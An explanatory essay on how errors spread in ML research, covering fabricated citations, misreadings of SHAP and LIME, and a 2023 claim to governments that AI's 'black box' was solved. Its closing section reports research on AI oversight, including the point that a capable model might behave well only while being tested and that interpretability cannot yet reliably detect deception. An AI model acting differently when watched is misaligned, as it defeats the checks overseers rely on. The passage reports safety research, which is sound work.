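Some published machine-learning papers contain invented references. GPTZero, which sells detection software, scanned 4,841 papers from the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, and listed 100 invented references in 51 of them. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found a higher rate, with at least two likely invented references in about one in twenty NeurIPS papers from that year. It also counts citations of real papers that get the author list badly wrong, which may explain part of the difference. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, most of them in 2025.

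Fabricated citations are hard to count. In January 2026, a preprint by İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 surveys of language models could not be traced. İlter replaced it in November with a correction, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026). The program used to check the citations had read them from PDF files, where lost spaces and stray text made real identifiers look invented. Using the surveys' source files instead, İlter found that 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

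This low rate is compatible with the one from Russinovich and colleagues because invented references cluster in a few papers. Two of İlter's 50 surveys contained 11 of the 13 invented references, so 4% of the surveys had at least two. Fifty surveys are too few for a firm comparison, but a writer who quotes either figure should say whether it counts references or papers.

Most of the fabrications İlter found combined parts of real papers. One gave the correct identifier for *Self-Refine* but invented its authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who clicked the link would have found a real paper and might have stopped checking. Google Scholar can also mislead people. Han, Manoharan and colleagues point out in *When Citations Lead Nowhere* that it lists works that other papers cite, so a paper that doesn't exist can appear there once enough people have cited it.

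Automatic checks help, but they raise false alarms. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested several on 467 faulty references and 2,889 correct ones from real manuscripts. The paper's own program caught 444 of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 149 correct ones. GPT-5.2 caught 366 and wrongly flagged 1,379, although it had raised no false alarms on a set whose errors the researchers had created. False alarms matter more when faults are rare. If 14 of 10,000 references were faulty, the paper's program would catch about 13 of them and wrongly flag over 500 others.

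The program in *CiteAudit* checks only whether a reference exists and has the right details, although the paper's full title includes the question "You Cited It, But Did You Read It?" It would accept a real paper cited for a claim it doesn't support. A correct sentence can also have a wrong reference. According to Fortune (2026), the NeurIPS organizers suggested that some authors had given a model a partial description of a paper and asked it to format the reference, which could produce this kind of error.

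### When a model explains SHAP scores

Some people give a chatbot a table of SHAP scores and ask for an explanation in plain English. Take the holiday flat again, with its scores of +$30 for bedrooms and −$12 for the review score. A chatbot might write:

> Guests pay $30 more for this flat because of its bedrooms. Better reviews would earn the owner another $12 a night.

Both numbers match the table, so a program that compared them with the scores would find no errors. But the first sentence turns a claim about the model into a claim about guests. The second presents a score as the effect of changing a feature, which SHAP doesn't calculate. An owner who believed the second sentence might spend money on improving reviews.

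A table of scores also leaves out the background data, the treatment of missing features and often the units. Unless someone supplies these, a chatbot may assume the most common choices. Anyone who asks a chatbot to explain such a table should include all three in the request.

The error rates from Peters and Chin-Yee, Onweller and colleagues, and Hirsch and colleagues are weak evidence of how often this happens, because none of these studies specifically tested explanations of feature scores or descriptions of interpretability methods. A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could ask several models how LIME's default table software draws its samples, once from memory and once with the code attached, and have two people mark the answers against the code.

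### A summary compared with its abstract

The following summary is an invented example, so it is not evidence about any model. It condenses the abstract of the October 2025 version of Jeon and colleagues' paper on t-SNE and UMAP, and contains several of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee looked for.

> Researchers routinely misuse t-SNE and UMAP, which do not preserve distances between clusters. A review of 136 papers and interviews with 20 experts show that poor knowledge of dimensionality reduction causes the misuse. Existing remedies have failed, so software should choose the projection automatically.

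| Abstract | Summary | Change | Effect on a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse "in visual analytics" | Misuse by "researchers" | Wider scope | A biologist might take it as a finding about biology |
| "Increasingly common" | "Routinely" | A trend becomes a level | Misleading for someone who wants to know the rate |
| Maps "often" distort distances between clusters | Maps "do not preserve" them | Lost qualifier | Mostly harmless, since the reader should check the original distances either way |
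| The review measures misuse, and interviews explain it | Both show the cause | Wrong account of the study | Makes the explanation look much better supported |
| Interviews with users and with specialists | "20 experts" | Two groups merged | Gives the users' answers too much authority |
| "Primarily" from limited literacy | Poor knowledge "causes" it | Lost qualifier | Hides other causes, such as fear of reviewers |
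| Existing attempts "have been ineffective" | Existing remedies "have failed" | Paraphrase | Harmless |
| Automation is a "controversial but pragmatic option" | Software "should" choose | An option becomes advice | Could lead someone to adopt it without knowing the objections |

The number 20 isn't in the abstract, but it matches the full paper, which reports interviews with 12 users and 8 specialists. A checker who has read only the abstract should mark such a detail as unconfirmed and look in the full text before calling it false.

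The change about the review is probably the most serious, because it makes an explanation based on interviews seem to be supported by 136 papers. It is also easy to miss, since every number in the sentence is right. Even a summary that matched the abstract on every point would repeat the abstract's overstatement about the cause of the misuse.

### If models keep citing the same papers

A mistake in one chatbot answer may reach only one reader. It could spread further if many models rely on the same few sources.

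There is good evidence that different language models favour the same papers. Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (*When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, 2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers, drawn from 120 on one machine-learning technique. The models saw real titles and abstracts but false authors and dates, and could cite at most ten papers per set. The most-cited tenth of the papers received between 23.3% and 30.2% of the citations, compared with 15.6% expected from random choice. Models from different companies preferred largely the same papers, so switching between them would remove less than half of this excess.

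Eight human experts showed no comparable preference, although one of them completed 41 of the 53 sets. In trial runs without the limit of ten, the models cited most of the papers they were given and showed no clear preference among them.

Models that work from memory also tend to suggest highly cited papers. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) removed the references from machine-learning papers and asked GPT-4 to suggest replacements. The median citation count of the real papers it suggested was 1,326 higher than that of the removed references. Results for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 were similar.

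This may spread bad descriptions of methods, but that is still conjecture. Both studies measured which papers the models chose, not how the models described them. An error would spread this way only if the favoured papers contained it, the models repeated it, and later writers copied it without checking. Greenberg's study of the muscle disease makes this plausible, because it shows that a few well-placed reviews can amplify a claim among human authors. But concentration could also improve descriptions of LIME, for example, if models sent more people to the original paper and fewer to surveys that misdescribe the method.

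### Using a model to catch errors

Human authors misreport their sources often enough that a model doesn't have to be perfect to be useful. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 in which model summaries contained fewer invented statements than human ones, though it warns that results can be unreliable when another model judges the summaries. The best summarizing step that Hirsch and colleagues tested made a mistake in about 1 of 110 sentences when summarizing a single document.

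Models have also found errors that authors, reviewers and editors missed. *AI-Powered Citation Auditing* (2025) describes an AI check of 1,212 references in 24 published, peer-reviewed papers. The check found three to five fabricated references, a retracted article and eight to twelve wrong years, with a false-alarm rate below 0.5%. Russinovich and colleagues report that checking a conference paper's references costs about $0.04.

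These are mostly errors in the details of references, which are easier to catch than a wrong account of a method. SciCoQA tests whether models can find mismatches between papers and code, which is closer to checking an account of a method. Even the best model tested missed more than half of the real cases, though newer models may do better. İlter's correction also shows how people and models can work together. A reader's question exposed the mistake, Claude helped prepare verdicts on the 326 doubtful references, and İlter then reviewed them.

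The safest way to use a language model as a checker is to ask it for passages that contradict the description, quoted exactly and with their location. A person can dismiss a false alarm in a minute by reading the passage. If the model finds no contradictions, the description may still be wrong.

### A short checking routine

1. Find out what the model worked from, including which version of the paper or software. If it worked from memory, use the answer only as a guide to what to look up.
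2. Split the summary into separate claims and find the passage behind each one. If the cited page doesn't support a claim, try the other pages cited in the answer before marking it as unsupported.
3. Compare the conditions, quantities and strength of each claim with the passage. Look especially for "often" or "in this sample" that has disappeared, and for findings that have become advice.
4. Check statements about how the method works against the paper, the code or later analysis, because a faithful summary can repeat the authors' own mistake.
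5. For each reference you rely on, check that the title, authors and identifier all belong to the same paper.
6. Decide which differences would change what a reader does, and correct those first.

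## Testing whether an error reached research design and peer review

Finding a misdescription of a method such as SHAP in a published study is not enough to show that it changed the research. The researchers may have copied the wrong sentence into their background section and then run the analysis they had already planned.

### Four conditions for influence

A misdescription changed a study if all of these are true:

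1. The study repeats the false claim, or its authors say they relied on it.
2. A choice in the study's design depends on the claim, such as which variables to keep or which checks to skip.
3. The conclusion changes when someone corrects the claim and redoes the work that depended on it.
4. No simpler explanation accounts for the choice, such as that the authors would have made it anyway.

An invented example meets all four. Researchers read in a tutorial that SHAP gives a score of zero only to features that don't affect the outcome. They ask employees 30 questions, train a model to predict who will resign, and run KernelExplainer on the prediction for a typical employee. Twenty questions score zero, so the researchers drop them and report that a ten-question survey is enough. But the zeros came from KernelExplainer's default limit of ten scored features. When a critic points this out, six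 of the dropped questions turn out to matter, and the short survey predicts resignations badly. Before reading the tutorial, the researchers had registered a plan that kept all 30 questions. Without that plan, a reader could reasonably suspect that they had wanted a short survey from the start.

Real cases rarely come with this much evidence. Redoing the work usually requires the study's data and code. Finding out what the researchers would have done without the misdescription is harder, and the evidence has to come from registered plans, earlier drafts, interviews or experiments. A study that fails the test may still be wrong, but there is not yet enough evidence to blame the misdescription.

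### Data-level claims in business research

Wang and colleagues counted how often business researchers used SHAP or LIME scores as evidence about the world. For the first version of their paper, from August 2024, they found more than 700 business papers from 2018 to 2024 that cited either method, and kept the 150 that had used one to explain a model. People and a language model coded the 181 papers in the current version.

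The coders were looking for data-level claims. In most of these, a paper stated that a feature raises or lowers the outcome, ranked features by their importance to it, or picked out the few that matter most. According to Wang and colleagues, Sánchez-Franco and Rey-Tienda (2023) claimed that SHAP revealed what actually drives hotel guests' satisfaction, and that managers should plan their services accordingly.

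The coders found such claims in 77 of the 181 papers (42.5%). The first version, which used a smaller sample, reported nearly the same share, 42%.

The coders counted statements of association ("customers who complain more tend to leave") as well as statements about causes, so 42.5% is not the share of papers that made causal claims. It is also not the share that misdescribed SHAP or LIME, since the coders were counting misuse. Wang and colleagues didn't record where the authors had learned the methods, so their review is not evidence that any of these claims came from a tutorial or survey.

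Some of the 77 papers may just be loosely written. "Income has a positive impact on repayment" is a data-level claim as it stands, but an author might have meant the model's prediction of repayment and shortened the phrase to save space. The coding rules don't fully settle such cases, partly because they contain an error. A paper needs a severity of 4 to count as misuse, but the printed scale runs only from 1 to 3, so another team couldn't apply the rule as written.

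### The gap between journals

Wang and colleagues found a much lower rate, 16.1%, among the 56 papers in leading journals. The figures for the remaining papers can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Papers | With data-level claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading journals | 56 | 9 | 16.1% |
| All others | 125 | 68 | 54.4% |
| Total | 181 | 77 | 42.5% |

The gap is about 38 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 25 to 51, so chance is a poor explanation. Reviewers at leading journals may well catch the error, but the same gap could arise if reviewing were identical everywhere.

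Suppose 10% of forecasting papers make data-level claims, compared with 70% of papers that try to explain people's behaviour. If 90% of the papers in leading journals are about forecasting, but only 26% of the others are, the share making data-level claims would be 16% in leading journals and 54% elsewhere. Authors who publish in leading journals may also have more statistical training, which would have made their papers more careful before any reviewer saw them.

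The comparison may partly be between reviewed and unreviewed work, because the first version's sample included working papers that had not yet gone through peer review. The gap also depends on which journals count as top journals. In the first version, Wang and colleagues classed 109 of 150 papers as coming from top journals, which they defined as those with a five-year impact factor above 5 or published by INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. The current version has more papers but only about half as many in the top group, so it presumably uses a stricter definition.

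A better comparison would follow the same papers through review. Many business researchers post a working paper before they submit it, so an auditor could code the claims in both the working paper and the published article. If "drives satisfaction" often becomes "predicts satisfaction" between the two versions, something in the process is correcting the claim. If the papers in leading journals were already careful as working papers, the difference came from the authors or from the editors' choice of papers.

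### How wrong the claims might be

A data-level claim based on SHAP may still be true. To test how wrong such claims can be, Wang and colleagues generated 81 datasets in which they knew how the outcome depended on each feature. They trained models on the data, explained the models with SHAP and LIME, and scored the explanations on direction (whether they correctly show that a feature raises or lowers the outcome) and strength (how well they reflect the size of its effect).

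In the current version, the explanations often looked accurate on average, but some were far off even when the model predicted well. The first version made the much harsher claim that SHAP and LIME explanations typically don't match the true relationships, "not even qualitatively", even with independent features and an accurate model. Anyone who cites the first version will pass on a stronger claim than the current one supports.

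Part of the harsher result follows from SHAP's formula. In the earlier example, the model's output is 2x + 1 and x averages 3, so the score for x is 2 × (5 − 3) = +4 when x is 5 and 2 × (1 − 3) = −4 when x is 1. Raising x raises the output in both cases, so someone who reads the sign of the score as the direction of the effect will be wrong whenever x is below average, however good the model is.

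Wang and colleagues suggest dividing each score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. In the example this gives 4 / 2 = 2 and −4 / −2 = 2, the correct slope both times. The correction works less well when the value is near the average, because the divisor is then very small. If x is 3.01 and the estimated score is off by 0.05, the estimated slope is off by 5.

Correlated features cause a problem that no calculation on the scores can fix. Suppose hotel guests' satisfaction depends linearly on cleanliness alone, and ratings of cleanliness and decor have a correlation of 0.95. A model that uses only decor would explain about 90% of the variation in satisfaction, since 0.95² is about 0.90. SHAP would correctly attribute the model's predictions to decor. A manager who took this as a finding about guests might redecorate when only better cleaning would improve satisfaction.

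Of the other remedies Wang and colleagues tried, raising some of LIME's settings helped considerably, but combining SHAP and LIME scores for the same model did not. They also averaged the explanations of several accurate models, but their main text and appendix conflict on whether this improves the direction of SHAP scores, so researchers shouldn't rely on it to correct direction. They advise using explanations to suggest hypotheses and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

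The simulations can't show how many of the 77 papers reached a false conclusion, because that depends on each paper's data. Someone would have to go through the papers one at a time.

### Two papers put to the test

Wang and colleagues single out a finance paper for promoting a machine-learning model with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a regression). The paper, Berger's *Explainable artificial intelligence and economic panel data* (2023), studies how financial risk spreads along supply chains. It analyses daily figures for 594 American companies with boosted trees, a model that adds up many small decision trees. In the abstract, Berger calls this setup "a fruitful alternative to interpretable regression approaches" and credits Shapley values with new economic insights.

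Economic insights are presumably about the economy, not just the model, so this looks like a data-level claim. But it isn't necessarily a false statement about what SHAP calculates, and nothing in the abstract suggests that a tutorial or survey misled the author. The paper may therefore fail the test's first condition.

The choice of method seems to depend on the belief that the scores carry economic information. But Berger also fitted a benchmark, a pooled regression that treats all the companies and days as one dataset. A critic can use it to check the conclusion. If the regression and the SHAP scores link the same variables to higher risk, correcting the interpretation of SHAP would change little besides the wording. If SHAP suggests a curved relationship that a straight-line regression would miss, the critic could add a curved term to the regression and see whether the pattern appears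 in data the model hasn't seen.

Another, simpler explanation is that a finance researcher with an accurate model has an obvious reason to ask what they can learn from it about the economy, and would probably have asked even without a misleading description of SHAP. The paper is a plausible case of misuse, but it isn't evidence that a misdescription changed a study.

The first version of the review by Wang and colleagues is a better test case because it contains a misdescription of its own, that LIME builds its artificial dataset by "sampling uniformly around the input datum". LIME's default software for tables doesn't do this, as explained earlier, so the first condition is met.

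The error could have affected a design choice. Wang and colleagues turned off the step that divides numerical features into brackets, because that step hides how the model behaves close to the input. This was sensible, and they based it on published mathematics, not on the mistaken sentence. But with the brackets off, the software samples from a bell curve centred on the training average unless the user also turns on the sample_around_instance option. A team that believed the samples were already local would have had no reason to turn it on.

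Even a specialist paper about misinterpretation can repeat a common error, though correcting it here probably wouldn't change the conclusion much. The first version's simulations used straight-line relationships, and a model that has learned a straight line has the same slope near the input as far from it. With a strongly curved model, the location of the samples could matter a good deal. Rerunning the LIME simulations with the option turned on would show whether the conclusion changes. The 42.5% isn't affected, because it comes from reading papers, not from running LIME.

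### Misreading with a tutorial to hand

People can also misread these methods when no one has misdescribed them. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company use one of two tools. Five used the SHAP package, and six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so a person can inspect the model directly. Each participant received a printed tutorial based on their tool's documentation.

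The model predicted whether people in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, which produced a spike at 38 in the charts. Only 4 of the 11 participants noticed the problem. One of the others said that age 38 seemed to have the highest positive influence on income, and that this "makes sense".

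On average, participants spotted fewer than half of the six problems, yet they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant admitted not fully understanding what SHAP values were but trusted them because the tool was popular.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw manipulated charts, in which the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants had less confidence in the model, but few mentioned any suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the people who saw the real charts did. Across all the groups, about two-thirds gave a rating above neutral. One person who had seen a manipulated SHAP chart said it made "actual sense" and explained why.

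Few participants could describe the charts accurately, even with the tutorial available, so people can misread SHAP without a misleading tutorial. But every participant had the same kind of tutorial, so the study can't show whether a better or worse one would have changed how well they understood the charts. Kaur and colleagues also doubt that participants had absorbed the tutorials.

The questions may have encouraged some of the confusion. The researchers asked about the relationship between "Age" and "Income", which sounds like a question about people. "Income" was also the name of the model's output, so a participant who used the word could have meant people's actual income or the model's prediction. A data scientist who answered with a claim about the data may have been answering the question as asked.

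A master's thesis, *Understanding Data Scientists' use of Explainability and Interpretability tools* (Baghele, 2021), repeated the design with ten participants and credit risk data, and got a different result. Nine of the ten noticed the spike caused by filled-in values, compared with four of 11 in the original study. If the two groups had been equally likely to notice it, a difference this large would occur about 2% of the time.

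Baghele found no strong signs that participants relied too heavily on the tools, and nobody trusted a tool because it was popular. Participants rated the model's readiness for use at only 2.85 out of 7. More often, they noticed something odd and didn't pursue it. One called a sudden jump in a chart "interesting" and then gave the highest rating for both understanding the explanation and finding it reasonable.

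The thesis used different data and online interviews, and its ten participants are too few to overturn the earlier results. But it suggests that the rate of misreading depends on the setting, so the 2020 findings may not hold for data scientists in general. The SHAP software has also changed since then.

The experiment on Airbnb prices by Dinu and colleagues is also sometimes relevant here. Its participants were online workers who had to pick the more accurate of two models, so it isn't a replication. SHAP's advantage over random scores came mostly from one version of the data.

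| Data | Correct with random scores | Correct with SHAP scores |
|---|---|---|
| 19 numerical features | 49.5% | 52.6% |
| The same features plus eight more, mostly categories | 60.2% | 69.5% |

People did better than chance even with random scores, which contain no information. Dinu and colleagues suggest that some participants ignored the scores and chose the model with the smaller error on the example shown, despite instructions not to rely on it. With the larger set of features, this shortcut gives the right answer in six of ten comparisons. If so, a better description of the scores would have made no difference to these participants.

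### What reviewers let through and what they ask for

Published papers show which claims reviewers allowed. In the review by Wang and colleagues, at least nine papers with data-level claims appeared in leading business journals. Overstated claims also get published in computer science. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, closely read 52 papers that present interactive graphics for inspecting and improving machine-learning models. Most of the papers aimed to improve a model or its data in some concrete way, but more often than not they didn't directly test whether they had. Many also relied on interpretability methods that often have no guarantee of faithfulness.

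This audit measures something different from the business review. A paper can describe its interpretability method accurately and still claim that its graphics will work for people and datasets it never tested. The sample was also selective, since Subramonyam and Hullman wanted papers with clear design goals and chose depth over coverage. After agreeing on their categories, they each coded a different share of the papers, so the results provide little evidence of how often two readers would agree. Their findings can't provide a rate of misuse in computer science to compare with the 42.5% for business.

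A published paper also doesn't show what its reviewers wrote. They may have missed an overstatement, objected to it without getting it changed, or asked for it. The interviews by Jeon and colleagues show only what authors expect reviewers to say. All of this evidence is thin and indirect, and it can't be used to estimate how often reviewers catch or introduce errors about interpretability methods.

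Reviewers' reports would be much better evidence, and some journals and conferences publish them. An auditor could search them for requests to add SHAP plots or heatmaps, and apply the same four conditions to each request. Suppose a reviewer asks for "a SHAP analysis to show what drives customers to leave". This request misstates what SHAP shows. If the submitted version had no such analysis, and the published version adds one along with a new recommendation to managers, the request probably changed the paper. The auditor would still have to check whether a proper analysis would support the recommendation, and whether the authors had planned to add it anyway.

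Many reviewer requests would be harmless. If a reviewer asks which features the model relies on, SHAP can help answer that. Journal checklists and reporting guidelines need to be read with the same distinction in mind. An instruction to "report the most important variables" is ambiguous, because it could mean variables that are important to the model or to whatever is being modeled. An author could follow it correctly or turn it into a claim about the data.

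The search should include reports in which reviewers caught an error, or the audit will make reviewers look worse than they are. These reports are easier to miss because the error was corrected before publication. Comparing the submitted and published versions would find some of them.

### Would researchers overreach anyway?

Perhaps the error comes mostly from researchers' aims, and tutorials have little to do with it. Researchers usually want to know why customers leave or what makes guests happy, and few managers care what a model relies on for its own sake. When Baghele asked data scientists what they had tried to find out with SHAP, one answered, "As an economist, I'm interested in sort of causality". Someone with that aim may draw causal conclusions from whatever tool is available, as people did with ordinary regressions long before SHAP.

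The results of Kaur and colleagues fit this explanation, since their participants misread the charts with a standard tutorial beside them. The hotel paper also fits, because its recommendations would be pointless if the scores described only a model. The low rate in leading journals counts somewhat against the explanation, because it shows that researchers can use SHAP and LIME without overreaching. But if those researchers mostly wanted forecasts, they had little reason to overreach.

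The two explanations, motive and misdescription, can both be true of the same paper. A researcher who already wants a causal answer may find a blog post that says SHAP reveals "what drives the outcome" and stop looking for a better method.

An easy first step would be to code how each of the 181 business papers describes SHAP or LIME. If the 77 papers with data-level claims misdescribe the methods no more often than the other 104, misdescription is unlikely to be a major cause of those claims. If the 77 misdescribe the methods far more often, the result is harder to interpret, because researchers who want a causal answer may choose a description that implies the method can give one.

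An experiment could separate the effect of the tutorial from the effect of the task. Researchers would receive the same data, model and SHAP scores, and write a paragraph of results. Half would get an accurate tutorial and half a common but misleading one. Within each half, some would report how the model makes its predictions, and the rest would advise a hotel manager. Coders would then mark the data-level claims without knowing which tutorial or task each researcher had received.

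To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 42.5% to 25%, the experiment would need about 115 people per tutorial, roughly twice the size of each group in the survey by Kaur and colleagues. Testing whether the tutorial matters more for one task than for the other would take considerably more people. If the task changes the rate a lot and the tutorial barely changes it, correcting tutorials won't do much to stop the overreach, and researchers would benefit more from methods that answer their original causal question.

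## Testing a safety or policy claim that rests on interpretability

In November 2023 a group of investors, academics and company founders told the US president that the AI industry had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how a model reaches its conclusions. Interpretability researchers replied that nobody had solved it. Many of the relevant documents are public, so a reader can trace the claim back towards the research that supposedly supported it.

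### One sentence, three audiences

On 30 October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that, among other things, required developers of powerful AI models to report to the government on their training and testing. Le (2024), in *The Stifling Potential of Biden's Executive Order on AI*, dates the open letter replying to the order to 3 November. The signers feared that the order would stifle open-source AI, models that anyone can download, study and change. Le's summary of the letter covers this fear but leaves out the claim about the black box.

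Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?*, quote the disputed sentence in full. In it, the signers acknowledge that safety advocates often bring up the black box, then claim that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz recruited the signers, who included Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the firm later made the same claim to the UK Parliament. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also made it to a forum of US senators. His wording in *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023) differs slightly, but the meaning is the same.

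| Document | Date | Wording | Research named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter to President Biden | 3 November 2023 | "have resolved this issue" | None in the sentence |
| Casado's statement to the Senate forum | 6 December 2023 | "have now solved this problem" | None in the whole statement |
| The firm's evidence to the House of Lords | Before February 2024 | "have resolved this issue" | None in the sentence |

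The three statements are not independent. Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the House of Lords, includes a passage about China that says "America's AI leadership is crucial" and then turns to the UK's place as a technological beacon. Casado's statement has nearly the same passage, so someone evidently adapted an American text for British readers and missed a country name. Citing all three documents gives the claim no more support than citing the letter alone.

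The claim can't be traced any further because the sentence doesn't say which advances it means. A checker can't compare it with a particular paper, as they could with a description of SHAP, so they have to look for any research available in late 2023 that could have justified it.

### What the sentence was for

Casado argued that open-source software is safer because thousands of people can read the code and find its flaws. An obvious objection is that this doesn't carry over to AI models, because most of what a language model does depends on billions of learned numbers that nobody can read line by line. The sentence about the black box answers this objection, and Casado concluded from it that the industry had secured "the integrity of open source code models".

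That conclusion wouldn't follow even if the first half were true. Someone would still have to apply the solution to each model and to each altered copy that people make after downloading it. In the same statement, Casado complained that people who predict disaster from AI offer "minimal or no data", but gave no data for the interpretability claim.

The firm could have accurately said that open models let independent researchers study the numbers inside them, although nobody can yet explain how a large model reaches its answers. That claim would still have helped its case. Its arguments about competition and academic research don't depend on whether models are black boxes, so correcting the sentence would remove its answer to one security objection but leave most of its case for open models intact.

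### Who disowned it

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, publicly rejected the claim. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, almost any machine-learning researcher should have known it was false. They also quote Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

Carmack, one of the people behind the claim, later said that it was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue", and admitted he hadn't proofread it. Casado, another, acknowledged when pressed that it wasn't true. Yudkowsky and Soares know of no attempt by the firm or the signers to correct the record with either government. They campaign against developing superhuman AI, so they have a reason to present the firm badly, and they could have missed a private correction. But Casado's Senate statement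 confirms the most important part of their account.

Carmack's admission also shows that someone who signs an open letter may agree only with its general aim, so a list of famous signers is poor evidence for any one technical sentence in it.

Critics of the claim have also exaggerated it. In a February 2024 note from his blog Astral Codex Ten, preserved on the archive page *A16Z*, Scott Alexander wrote that the firm "testified" that the logic behind AI decisions "is now fully transparent", and suggested that this might be perjury. But the firm had made its claim in a letter, while perjury requires a sworn statement, and its wording was weaker than "fully transparent". Alexander added that no AI researcher would support the claim, but LeCun, one of the best-known AI researchers, had signed the letter.

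### What officials did with it

The claim doesn't seem to have persuaded the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Its *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) explains that people call these models black boxes because it isn't always possible to trace how an input leads to an output. The committee expected some improvement in interpretability within three years. It also wrote that language models could help public services if developers overcame several problems, including interpretability.

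The committee had seen the firm's evidence, because the committee cites it on other points, such as the danger that large companies will use safety rules to shut out competitors. It also had over 900 pages of other written evidence and 41 expert witnesses, and it noted that some organizations might have an interest in exaggerating or downplaying risks. The claim fails the first step of the previous section's four-part test of influence, because the committee described the problem as unsolved.

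Another parliamentary committee took the same view that May. According to Wired-Gov, which republishes official notices, the committee called the black box perhaps the most far-reaching challenge in governing AI. It concluded that if nobody can inspect a model's reasoning, there must be stronger tests of its outputs.

In the United States, the outcome was closer to what the signers wanted. Fortune (2024) reported in July that the Commerce Department saw no need yet to restrict open models. The department was answering a question set by Biden's order, and an official explained its position by citing the importance of open systems. Crediting or blaming the disputed sentence for this outcome would require evidence that officials relied on it, beyond the fact that the policy suited the signers.

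### Where the misconception came from

On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, people disagreed about whether researchers shared the blame. One critic granted that Anthropic's interpretability team had been open about how much work remained, but suspected that bold statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" had encouraged the belief that the problem was solved. The critic asked researchers to write more defensively.

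Sparse autoencoders deal with the fact that a network can store more concepts than it has neurons. *The Story So Far*, another Astral Codex Ten piece, gives the example of neurons 1 and 2 firing together for "cat" and neurons 1 and 3 for "chair". A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns a long list of such patterns, called features, and rebuilds the activity of one layer from a few of them at a time. In a common version, training minimizes

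|x − Σ fⱼ · dⱼ|² + λ · Σ fⱼ, adding over all features j

where x is the layer's activity, dⱼ is the pattern for feature j, and fⱼ is how strongly that feature is present (never below zero). The first part penalizes a poor reconstruction. The second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets how heavily. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and give it a name.

Others on the forum replied that the firm alone was at fault. One pointed out that Chris Olah, who led the Anthropic work, had told The New York Times that there were "lots of other challenges ahead of us". Another thought that the firm had lied to governments and that hype had nothing to do with it.

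The statement about sparse autoencoders in the critic's example comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues), which Anthropic published in May 2024, more than six months after the letter. A likelier influence on the letter is *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues), from October 2023, which studied a toy language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. Anthropic announced it with some excitement, saying that the next main obstacle to interpreting large models was engineering rather than science. That was still an obstacle, and nobody had yet shown that the technique worked on a large model, but a hurried reader might have taken the announcement to mean that the hard part was over.

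Even the 2024 statement claims much less than the firm did. It says that people can give sensible names to features, which are parts of the model's activity. To explain a conclusion, a researcher would also need to know how the parts combine and whether any are missing. The features came from one layer of one model. In a passage on how hard such results are to evaluate, the paper states that it's "unclear that they're really getting at the fundamental thing we care about".

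So the researchers stated the limits, and a careful reader of either paper could not have concluded that the problem was solved. The request for defensive writing still seems reasonable, because it would take so little effort. "Sparse autoencoders find some interpretable features in one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet" is only a few words longer and much harder to misuse.

Nobody in the argument knew what whoever wrote the disputed sentence had read. The accusation of lying also requires that the writer knew the sentence was false at the time, which Casado's later admission doesn't establish. Drafts or emails might settle both questions. Either way, the firm was responsible for checking what it told governments.

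### What laboratories say about their own tools

Researchers at the leading laboratories have since been fairly frank about what they can't do. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes what remains unsolved in the branch of the field that tries to work out a network's internal calculations. Its co-authors include Nanda and several Anthropic researchers.

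In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that for decades most people thought it impossible to understand AI models, and he credits Olah with one of the first systematic attempts. He is optimistic about recent progress but warns that developers still don't understand their own systems. He sets Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

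Nanda was more pessimistic in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Current tools make errors and miss things, so finding no sign of deception can't show that there is none. Nanda doesn't expect tests of outward behaviour to be highly reliable either, because a capable model might behave well only while being tested. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one safeguard among several.

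Jack Lindsey of Anthropic later wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, and that the team is moving towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text have had more success, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in production. The team says they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

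| Author | Statement | What kind of statement it is | A retelling that goes too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Anthropic aims to detect most model problems by 2027 | A goal | "Interpretability will catch dangerous models by 2027" |
| Nanda | Interpretability won't reliably find deception | A forecast | "Interpretability is useless for safety" |
| Lindsey | The tools can't yet be a primary line of defence | A report on the present | "Anthropic has given up on interpretability" |

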